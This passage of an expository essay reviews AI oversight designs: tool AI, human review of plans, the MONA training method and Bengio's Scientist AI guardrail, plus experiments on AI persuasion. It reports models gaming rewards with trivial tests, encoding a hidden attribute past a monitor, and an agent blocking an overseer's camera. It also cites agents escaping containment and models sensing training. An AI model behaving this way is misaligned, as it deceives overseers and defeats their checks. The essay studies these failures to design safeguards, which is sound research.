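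He also thought a tool would be safer than an oracle. Researchers at the time mostly imagined an oracle as a confined AI with goals of its own, whereas Karnofsky's tool has none. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of his critique, he accepts that the tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but sees "no reason to expect intentional trickery". People could study its reasoning without fear of being misled, and use the tool to test a goal before giving that goal to an agent.

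Some critics told Karnofsky that a tool would need to collect data to score its options well, and that collecting data is itself a kind of action. He replied that the tool would treat its data set, D, as fixed. If more data would help, it could display what to collect and why. Other critics expected any powerful AI to come from a program that rewrites itself, and to end up as an agent. He answered that people could stop the rewriting after a set number of rounds, and the result would be another tool.

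### What the search has to do

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky points out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A planner for harder problems needs shortcuts that determine which plans it considers, so its answer depends on those shortcuts as well as on how it scores the plans.

His example is the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check whether a sequence of moves solves it. But researchers needed 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. An AI that outdid people at problems like this would have to do original research and write its own programs. It would be very different from a fixed calculation on fixed data, and its programmers would have to understand it well enough to know it was safe.

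Explaining the answer is hard too. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, people may have to trust that it works.

Designers could make the AI prefer plans that people understand, but then it would be choosing explanations for their effect on people's minds. A commenter illustrated the danger with a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and is told by the AI that they will certainly die soon. The patient then dies by suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate. If the AI's score depended on a good outcome instead of an accurate prediction, it could score higher by giving a false explanation that led people to choose well.

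Whether a tool has an incentive to mislead people depends on what it predicts for each plan, which Karnofsky's description doesn't specify. One commenter on the repost asked about this. The tool could predict what would happen if people carried out the plan, or what would happen if the program displayed it. The following example uses invented numbers.

| Message | Lives saved if people carry out the plan | Chance that they accept it | Lives saved on average if the program displays it |
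|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, described accurately | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Plan B, described accurately | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Plan A, described misleadingly | 100 | 95% | 95 |

If a tool compares plans by predicting the results of carrying them out, it ranks A first, and describing A misleadingly wouldn't improve those results. If it instead predicts the results of displaying each message, it picks the misleading one. Programmers could choose the first kind of prediction, much as Holtman's AI plans for a world that its designers have altered. This is a good defence of Karnofsky's claim about trickery, but it doesn't help if the tool ranks a bad plan first by mistake and people fail to notice.

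Yudkowsky wrote that he had tried to work out what people gain by approving an AI's suggestion, and how much, but had made little progress in stating it precisely. He did not say that human approval was worthless.

### The best-looking of a million plans

A small model gives part of the answer. An AI considers N plans and shows people the one that they will find most appealing. The appeal of each plan is

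A = V + E,

where V is its true value and E is the error in people's judgment. Let V be 0 for an average plan, so that a plan picked at random has an expected value of 0. Suppose first that V and E are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected true value of a plan with appeal a is then

𝔼(V | A = a) = a × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)) = a/2,

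where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Half of the winner's apparent advantage is real, however many plans the AI considers. People should expect to be disappointed, but a longer search still finds them a better plan.

Now suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are more common. For example, let the chance that E is greater than x be 1/x² for every x above 1, and leave V unchanged. The winning plan then looks like this:

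| Plans considered | Appeal, normal errors | True value, normal errors | Typical appeal, heavy-tailed errors | True value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 12 | about 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 120 | about 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1,200 | about 0.003 |

When people's errors in judging plans are heavy-tailed, a longer search makes the top-rated plan look far better while its true value falls towards that of a random plan. Among a million plans, the largest errors differ from one another by hundreds of points, but true values rarely differ by more than a few, so the top-rated plan is the one people overrate most.

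The risk of approving a flawed plan depends on the kind of plan. A driver who misjudges a route makes a small error and soon notices it on the road. But a plan to rebuild a country's power grid might contain a flaw that nobody recognises and that outweighs everything else about it.

The model may also be too optimistic, because it treats errors as unrelated to true value. If the most harmful plans also have the harm that is easiest to overlook, the winning plan will be worse than a random one.

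Karnofsky's tool ranks plans by P, not by their appeal. But the same arithmetic applies to errors in P, which are the designers' mistakes rather than the readers'. Human approval then works as a second check, which is most useful when reviewers and designers make different mistakes.

### Ten checkers and the change ranked 1,000th

Reviewers could look only at the potentially dangerous changes a plan would make, rather than judge the whole plan. Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed this in the comments on Yudkowsky's article *Low impact*.

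Christiano suggested an AI that avoids any change it predicts people would call problematic if asked. Nobody would have to list the forbidden changes or write a formula for impact. If the AI was bad at predicting people's answers, it would be unsure about many changes and could behave cautiously.

He argued that this could work at least as well as an impact penalty. Suppose an AI can't learn which changes are important but can learn which are big, and 1% of big changes are important. It can then treat each big change as having a 1% chance of being important, and either avoid the change or ask about it. An AI with an explicit measure of impact would have no more information than this.

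Yudkowsky's objection was that people can check only a limited number of things. He imagined ten checkers who can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day without getting sloppy, for a total of 40 detailed and 400 quick checks. If the AI ranks the catastrophic change 1,000th in order of concern, nobody checks it, and it goes ahead as long as the AI is allowed to act at all.

Suppose, using Christiano's figure of 1%, that 100 of the 10,000 big changes in a plan are important, and the AI can't tell which. The checkers' 440 checks would cover about four of the important ones. Checking the whole list would take them more than three weeks, which would make the AI very slow. If they instead forbade every change they hadn't checked, the AI would do almost nothing. More checkers would help in proportion to their number, but an AI that could move the important changes near the top of the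 list would help much more.

The two disagreed about whether an AI could learn to do that. Christiano thought that learning had a better record than defining such things by hand. Yudkowsky feared that the AI would learn some odd version of "problematic" that worked until the AI had new options and then failed, just as the right pattern of static can fool an image classifier. He also expected that a system strict enough to catch the disasters would raise a huge number of false alarms.

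Christiano was most concerned about the move from a weak AI with simple plans to a smarter one with cleverer plans. Some of that cleverness might go into making a plan look low-impact, which would make the ranking least reliable for the plans that most needed checking.

### Approving each step before its results are known

In 2014, Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents", which predict how highly a human overseer would rate each action after careful thought and take the one with the highest predicted rating, rather than looking for the action with the best consequences. Such an agent may still carry out a project that lasts for years, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step. It still picks the option that looks best, so the selection problem remains, though people can usually judge one step better than a whole plan.

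*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", turns a similar idea into a way of training AI agents by reinforcement learning. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers would not want if they understood it. It mainly targets hacks that need at least two steps, each of which may look harmless by itself, such as disabling a check and then doing what the check was meant to prevent.

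Ordinary training chooses the action at step i to maximise

rᵢ + 𝔼(rᵢ₊₁ + rᵢ₊₂ + … ),

the reward for this step plus all the rewards expected later. This teaches the AI to prepare for later rewards in any way that works, including ways that nobody understands. MONA maximises only

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. BoMAI, the AI in the sealed room, cares about a whole episode, whereas an agent trained with MONA is rewarded for one step at a time. All the long-term planning that training encourages comes from the overseer's foresight.

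Farquhar and colleagues prove the benefit with a causal influence diagram, the kind of diagram that showed when a news app gains by changing its readers' tastes. Under ordinary training, chains of arrows run from an action through every later situation to every later reward, so the AI has an incentive to control them all. Under MONA, the chains stop at the current step, so the AI gains nothing by setting up a hack for later, even if it knows how. It still has an incentive to control the approval itself, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

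### Easy tests, coded loan reports and a blocked camera

The experiments compared the two methods in three small settings, with exactly the same rewards for both. The methods differed only in whether training credited an early step with later rewards.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. The program's score depended on how many tests it passed. One problem was to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides. If all ten tests use triangles that do, each test is correct, but a program that always answers "True" passes them all.

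Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests of this kind. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had set aside. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward and wrote better programs. This pattern held over ten training runs with each method. The model was already good at programming before training, so Farquhar and colleagues told it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution, so that training had something to improve. They believe that this affected what it learned in subtle ways.

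The second setting was a review of invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then read only the rewritten version and accepted or rejected the application. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, but whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it only 70% of the time.

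The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through its tone. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When she was Welsh, and the right answer was to accept, the rewritten version was favourable and mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it included a warning that she had very little disposable income. The monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1, yet the decisions were more accurate than they could have been without the nationality. Changing the nationality label on other applications sharply reduced this model's accuracy but made no difference to the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

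A mistake by the researchers suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide what it was doing. In one experiment they accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still passed the information on through its tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but weaker evidence about the effects of monitoring.

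The third setting was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent that put one box in after 10 steps would score 0.9. An agent that first blocked the camera's view with a box could push both boxes in, and would score 1.7 if this took 30 steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

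Here the researchers calculated approval from how valuable each move would be to an agent that behaved as intended. This is a generous assumption, because real overseers would not start with the right answer. The researchers then added random errors to the approval. When the errors were large, an agent that looked only one step ahead did worse, but the researchers could still find a planning horizon long enough for the agent to do the task and too short for it to learn the hack.

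A fourth experiment, in which two AIs bid against each other in a series of auctions, gave no clear result. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to make the AIs collude by taking turns to win at very low prices. The AIs tried several ways of signalling to each other but always went back to competing, as they did under MONA.

### If the overseer waits to see what happens

Approval works only if it comes before the results, even though checking the results seems like a good way to improve it.

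Farquhar and colleagues tested this in their loan experiment. They passed the rewritten application to a separate decision-maker, which training did not change, and based the approval on its decision instead of a model's rating. The hack came back, because the model being trained learned to write positively or negatively depending on the applicant's nationality, and the decision-maker responded to the tone even though it had not been trained to.

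Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval by how little each one depends on results. In the most cautious method, the overseer imagines finishing the job themselves and approves an action if it would help. This limits the AI to plans that the overseer could carry out. In a less strict method, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be, assuming that the AI will finish the job. They expect this method to be right in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than making one.

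An overseer could also ask stronger forecasters, for example by opening a prediction market. But traders in a market on the loans might notice the hidden code and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the code without knowing it existed. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the final result and rewards every step based on it is doing ordinary training.

### What MONA gives up

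In 2016, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an AI trained with MONA would be very unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. In Go, missing the move would be a pure loss, since the rules define winning exactly. In most other work, a plan that nobody understands may be brilliant or may only exploit a fault in the reward, and MONA discourages both kinds of plan.

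The AI loses less performance this way than if it imitated people. The MONA paper proves that if the approval for each action equals the value an expert could achieve from the resulting situation, the trained AI does at least as well as the expert. It can do better by finding a better next step than the expert would have chosen. If the approval reflected perfect foresight, the AI would find the best possible plan. But the paper gives no figure for how much performance MONA would lose in a realistic task, and it doesn't recommend MONA for present systems, favoring better monitoring instead.

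MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could look at the tests and write a program that just lists the expected answers. Flattering a user also takes one step. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough that people can judge it and that it can't do unacceptable harm by itself. Farquhar and colleagues admit that this could be a severe limit for a very capable AI.

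If an AI that only advises hands over a complete plan to cure a disease in one document, the plan counts as a single step under MONA. If the AI's reward is the reader's approval of that document, it still has a strong incentive to make the plan look good. For MONA to prevent this, people would have to ask for the plan in pieces and approve each piece before seeing the next, which is slower. They could also ask the AI to justify each piece, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that such explanations make single-step hacks more likely.

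Removing an incentive also does not guarantee good behaviour, because an AI might have acquired goals from another part of its training and pursue them over many steps, even though MONA never rewarded it for doing so.

### Systems that act and systems that wait for approval

All these forms of approval take time. Suppose an AI needs an hour to write a plan and a person needs an hour to review it. If a new AI is a hundred times faster, the job still takes just over an hour, and the review accounts for 99% of that time. As the AI gets faster, a firm could save a larger share of the total time by removing the reviewer.

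The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that AI systems that act will outcompete those that only advise. He thought agents would also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time, while a tool has to wait for people to make those choices.

Yudkowsky had made a related point in his reply to Karnofsky, who thought that software naturally makes suggestions. Yudkowsky answered that most software acts without suggesting anything first. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without anyone's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that wait for their decision and forget the rest.

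Karnofsky had considered the argument that people would build agents to gain power over their rivals. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore research on making agents safe, so the right response was to stop such people from launching them. This is a reasonable answer about reckless people, but a systems administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post described how careful people also end up building agents. When he wants something done, he writes a program that answers a question. Once it answers reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. Karnofsky's own plan for data collection was similar, since he would have let a tool skip human review of particular steps after those steps had proved to work.

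An undated forum post, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, judged both sides' predictions "fairly wrong" because AI systems had become far more general than supporters of tool AI expected but were still "extremely non-agentic". The description of AI systems as non-agentic is now out of date.

Farquhar and colleagues note that by 2025, developers were increasingly training language models with reinforcement learning over many steps, which rewards a whole sequence of actions instead of a single answer.

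That change is in the direction Branwen predicted, but it is weaker evidence that agents win in competition, because developers can build agents before anyone knows whether they outperform a tool with a careful reviewer. A firm has reason to keep its reviewers as long as the mistakes they catch would cost more than the delay they cause. That reason weakens as agents get faster and make fewer mistakes, even if the remaining mistakes are the most serious ones.

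## Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no goals

If AI agents work too fast for people to review their actions, another AI could review them, but it would have to be trustworthy. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wants to build a reviewer with no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call this design Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, and people or separate programs would decide what to do with the estimate.

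Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to develop the design. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports initial funding of $40 million, while TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports $30 million.

Bengio and his coauthors trace unwanted goals to two common training methods. A language model learns to continue text written by people, so it may pick up human aims such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for what its answers achieve, including pleasing the user. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio cites 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

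### Theories that explain and a machine that answers

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions, always with a probability.

The world model gives each theory a weight that depends on how well it fits the data and how simple it is:

weight ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length),

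where the length is the number of bits needed to write the theory down. A theory that is ten bits longer than another has to fit the data about a thousand times better to get the same weight. The inference machine then averages the theories' predictions using these weights.

Suppose two theories about a new drug fit the data equally well and are equally simple. One predicts that the drug will damage the liver in 40% of patients, and the other predicts no damage. Keeping both theories and averaging their predictions gives a risk of 20%, which reflects the uncertainty about which theory is right. Ordinary training might settle on either theory, and a system that settled on the second would report no danger.

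Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the average over them. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the network's approximation closer to the single answer that is correct given the data and the preference for simple theories. That answer may still be wrong about the world.

Scientist AI's designers argue that an AI can be a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, goals, and enough ways to act on the world. Scientist AI is meant to have intelligence but no goals, and its only action is to report a probability.

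*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version. A Predictor, Q, estimates probabilities. An Explainer suggests statements that might help, and Q estimates how likely each is to be true. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might suggest a proof sketch, and Q might be more confident after evaluating the steps than from the conjecture alone. LawZero describes this arrangement as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator.

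### Separating facts from what people say

Before training, a program labels each piece of data as a fact or as something somebody said. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. If the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the only fact recorded is that the society made the claim. Q has to estimate separately the probability that the claim is true.

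When Q learns from a record of a claim, the Explainer must include among the possible explanations that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues expect this to teach Q to look for facts, because one fact can explain what many people say. For example, the fact that the Earth is round explains the reports of sailors, astronomers and astronauts, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation.

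People would then ask Q whether a statement is true, instead of what a person would say about it. But for many statements, such as those about people's intentions, no record shows whether they are true. Q could learn to interpret "this is true" as "informed people would say this", which would fit much of the same data. Bengio and colleagues argue that a wrong interpretation would usually conflict with measurements, paraphrases and translations, and they propose tests to find these conflicts. They present this claim as an assumption that still needs checking.

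### What the Predictor assumes about its own answers

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. The 2025 proposal includes a similar option, in which Scientist AI could forecast what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect on anything. This would prevent an election forecast from coming true because voters had read it.

The 2026 design works differently. It generally predicts what will happen if people do receive the answer. Let y be an event, x the circumstances and q the probability that the system might release. The system looks for a q that satisfies

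q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Q̃ is the released answer, as distinct from the Predictor's own estimate. "Do" means that something outside the Predictor sets the released answer to q, so the Predictor works out the effects of releasing q without treating it as evidence about the past. For example, when a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, the announcement is evidence that the bank was already weak. If somebody sets the announcement regardless of the bank's condition, it is not evidence about the bank, but it may still frighten depositors.

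A forecast that satisfies the equation remains accurate after people respond to it. Applied to profits, this consistency rule makes the system publish 10.5 for the company whose profit is 6 if nobody reads the forecast. This is the self-confirming prediction that the counterfactual oracle was designed to avoid. The Predictor can also estimate what the profit would be if the system released nothing, and that forecast would be 6.

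Sometimes several forecasts satisfy the equation, as 10%, 60% and 90% do in the bank run example. Choosing one of them is a choice about what depositors will do. So that the Predictor doesn't make this choice secretly, a separate program, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, makes it by a written rule that people can inspect. If the rule were to prefer the forecast least likely to lead to harm, the Scaffold would presumably publish 10%.

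There may also be no consistent forecast. Suppose a flood has an 80% chance of causing deaths if people ignore the danger and a 20% chance if they evacuate, which they do when the forecast is 50% or more. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high. The Scaffold can then release the forecast with the smallest error. In this example, that forecast is about 50%, which is wrong by about 30 percentage points.

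The paper is less clear about which forecast its safety theorem covers. One definition uses a value that approximately satisfies the consistency equation, while the definition of the guarded system uses Q(y | x), the Predictor's estimate without the "do" term. That estimate averages over what the system might release, so the two values can differ.

### Training that ignores consequences

Predicting the effects of an answer could give an AI a reason to choose answers for their effects. The design tries to prevent this during training. Q learns from a fixed set of data, and the training process may not reward or select a version of Q for what its answers would cause. Developers therefore may not choose between two versions by their accuracy after release, since a version could do well by making the world easier to predict. They can still add what happened after release to the data for a later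 training run.

This also removes Q's incentive to lie about an option to keep people from trying it, because Q gets no reward for forecasts that people act on.

Bengio and colleagues call the property "consequence invariance" and define it with a kind of symmetry. They consider every way of rearranging possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and keeps the initial probabilities the same. If σ is such a rearrangement, a consequence-invariant Predictor satisfies

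Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast controls which is more likely. Any forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward move comes true, so accuracy alone isn't enough to determine what Q should predict. A Predictor with the goal of moving the number to 5 could forecast a more than 50% chance of an upward move whenever the number was below 5.

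The definition covers swapping up and down, so if Q gives a 70% chance of moving up from 2, it must give a 30% chance of moving up from −2. A Predictor that pushes the number towards 5 would need to give a more than 50% chance of moving up from both 2 and −2, so it breaks the rule. But one that pushes the number towards 0 obeys it, because swapping up and down leaves 0 where it is. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the definition.

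They prove that the ideal set of answers has this symmetry. They don't expect a partly trained Predictor to have it, and only require training to treat mirror-image Predictors alike. Such training could still produce a Predictor that pushes towards 5 by chance, but if the starting point is also symmetrical, that Predictor is no more likely than one that pushes towards −5. The safety argument therefore also has to show that dangerous Predictors are rare.

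### Withholding answers that would cause harm

A guardrail checks each answer before its release. Designers describe a harmful event H, such as the system copying itself to an outside server or persuading its operators to turn off monitoring. Q then estimates the chance of H if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The guardrail withholds the answer if

logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, withhold) ≥ α,

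where c is the context, α is a limit that people choose, and logit p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

This works much like an impact penalty whose baseline is the world where the answer is withheld. It counts only changes in the chance of H, so a cure for cancer can change the world without counting toward the limit. The designers still have to define harm, and they can leave things out, like anyone who lists forbidden effects. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm able to withstand a strong optimiser might itself solve the alignment problem. They argue that H can be imperfect here because Q isn't trained to get around it.

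The formula is strictest about answers that make rare events more likely. If α is 0.5, it withholds an answer that raises the chance of H from 0.1% to 0.2%, a logit difference of about 0.69, but releases one that raises it from 50% to 60%, a difference of about 0.41. This suits catastrophes that are otherwise very unlikely better than it suits everyday medical risks. In medicine, withholding an answer may also do harm.

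The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous even with the guardrail. It states that

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

To define R, Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised Predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

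They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually damages 100 users, and the guardrail has to approve 100 harmful messages to each user. If 1% of Predictors would make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all of them would be 10^(−20,000).

But errors in a neural network are often related. If one Predictor in a hundred wrongly classified a certain style of flattery as harmless, that single mistake could let through all 10,000 messages, and the share would be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that their argument weakens if harmful errors barely affect the training score. They also restrict the argument to harms that need coordinated or very large errors.

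LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, describes the chance of a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. The argument depends mostly on those conditions. Nobody has measured C or R, and according to Bengio and colleagues, neither can be computed directly in practice. Experiments could show that a claimed value of R is too low, but they could not confirm it on their own.

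### Who decides in each use

In scientific research, the system would suggest hypotheses with their probabilities, and researchers would decide which to pursue. It could also help them plan experiments by finding those for which competing theories predict different results. For example, if two theories each have a 50% probability, and one gives a reaction a 90% chance while the other gives it 10%, observing the reaction raises the first theory's probability to 90%. If both theories gave the reaction a 90% chance, observing it would leave their probabilities unchanged. The researchers would still decide whether the experiment was worth its cost and danger.

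Scientist AI could also estimate the risk of an action proposed by another AI. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the chance of harm, and a program would block the patch if the estimate was above a set limit. People would define the harm and set the limit in advance, but they wouldn't have to approve each patch. This avoids the delay that gives firms a reason to remove human reviewers. But without human review of each action, an error in Q or in the definition of harm could affect thousands of decisions before anyone noticed.

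*AI Safety* treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. According to TRT World, Bengio told The Guardian that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Overseeing the most capable agents safely would therefore require a Predictor trained on a comparable scale.

The 2025 proposal also includes using Scientist AI as a research tool for building superintelligent AI more safely. People would rely on its advice for decisions they might not be able to reverse.

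### What LawZero has built and measured

LawZero has not reported training a complete Scientist AI. The 2026 paper contains no experiments. It describes what the program that labels facts and claims must do, but does not provide such a program. Researchers have trained neural networks to propose causal theories in proportion to their probability, but Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this work covered only short theories in particular fields.

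The short-term plan is to adapt an existing language model into a guardrail. The full Predictor would have to be trained from scratch to avoid inheriting human drives. Bengio has said that LawZero wants to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for full-scale training. LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms.

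An experiment on LawZero's research page used ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Some also learned to distinguish random noise from dropout, which developers have used in training to switch off parts of a network. A model might therefore be able to detect when it is being trained. This matters for any safety argument based on behaviour during training, but the experiment didn't test whether Scientist AI would work.

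### Goals inside a strong predictor

A Predictor trained on fixed data could still have goals. Rubi and Johannes made the same argument about oracles trained on records that no prediction had affected. Bengio and colleagues would include in the training data small, deliberately constructed cases in which predictions affect outcomes, so that Q can learn how to handle its own influence. This could teach Q to predict such effects, but it wouldn't prove that Q has no preference among them.

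Their main reply is that each question has one correct probability, so a Predictor with a hidden goal would have to give wrong answers to pursue it, and training penalises wrong answers. Q also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. This is persuasive for a fully trained Predictor, but real training stops before that point, and a few small errors in the right places might be enough to advance a hidden goal.

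A hidden goal might also show up in the Explainer's reasoning. But the network could hold beliefs that it never puts into words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully solved this problem, and they rely on the rarity argument for the remaining cases.

The ideal answers could be unsafe too if the most likely explanation of the data involved a hostile agent, like the simulated aliens that Wei Dai described for BoMAI. Bengio and colleagues reply that an honest Predictor would recognise the agent as dangerous and raise its estimates of harm, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This is a good reply if the agent's intentions can be inferred from the data, but an agent that had behaved harmlessly so far would be harder to recognise.

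### A predictor with an obedient user

A user could turn Scientist AI into an agent without changing it. They would ask what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The Predictor would supply the intelligence, and the user the goal and the ability to act. If the user always followed the answers, the two together would have all three things that Bengio and colleagues consider necessary for a dangerous agent. A simple program could replace the user and run the loop much faster.

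A person would at least have chosen the goal. But Bengio and colleagues argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to gain power and avoid being switched off. An accurate prediction of what such an agent would do might include those steps, and a user who followed it would take them even though the Predictor has no goals.

They raised this possibility themselves and proposed that another copy of Scientist AI check each answer. In the 2026 paper, they argue that agency is safer in a separate program, where people can inspect its goals, than hidden inside a neural network. They also use this arrangement to answer the old objection that tools can't compete with agents, because the surrounding program can search, run code and act while the Predictor only estimates. Developers could add records of those actions to the data for a later training run, but they could not reward or select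 the Predictor for the actions' results.

The theorem doesn't show that such a combined system is safe. Checking each answer may not be enough, because small risks can add up. Suppose each of 1,000 answers raises the logit of a disaster's probability by 0.01, far below the limit of 0.5 in the earlier example. If these increases add up, a one-in-a-million chance becomes about 2%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a total risk budget for a series of answers, but they leave the details to later work.

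A user with harmful aims could ask for a biological weapon or propaganda aimed at particular voters, and an honest Predictor would be useful to them because its answers were accurate. The guardrail could refuse, but it is separate from the Predictor, so someone who stole or controlled the Predictor could run it without the guardrail. Bengio acknowledged in an interview with Fortune that even a safe method could be misused, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). He and his coauthors therefore call for tight security around the system, as well as laws and international treaties.

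## How well people filter AI advice in practice

An AI that only advises is safe only if people reject its bad advice. Researchers have tested how often they do, usually by giving them deliberately wrong advice. In one trial, wrong AI predictions rarely led pathologists to make mistakes. In another experiment, people solving puzzles accepted about four in five wrong answers. People filter advice better when they soon find out whether earlier advice was right, and worse when they have to approve many things in a row or know too little to check the answer.

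### Persuading people who are free to disagree

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most experiments, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

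The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems' effect was 4.6 points larger than theirs. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average.

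In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

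Participants were bad at noticing which claims were false. The share of their partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the partner had "lied or made things up". False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

In a larger set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 participants across 707 political issues and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate. Persuasive models aren't always inaccurate, though. In the 2026 experiments, some models made more accurate claims on average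 than the human persuaders, and others made far less accurate ones.

In both sets of experiments, the AI was trying to persuade people, a motive that many designs for advisory AI try to remove. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the 2026 conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. This is reassuring about political opinions, which people have time to reconsider, but less so about a decision that somebody makes during the conversation and can't take back, such as releasing an AI from its box.

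### Accepting a wrong answer

The effect of AI advice is easier to judge on factual questions, where researchers know the correct answer, than on political issues, where persuasion may be harmless or even useful.

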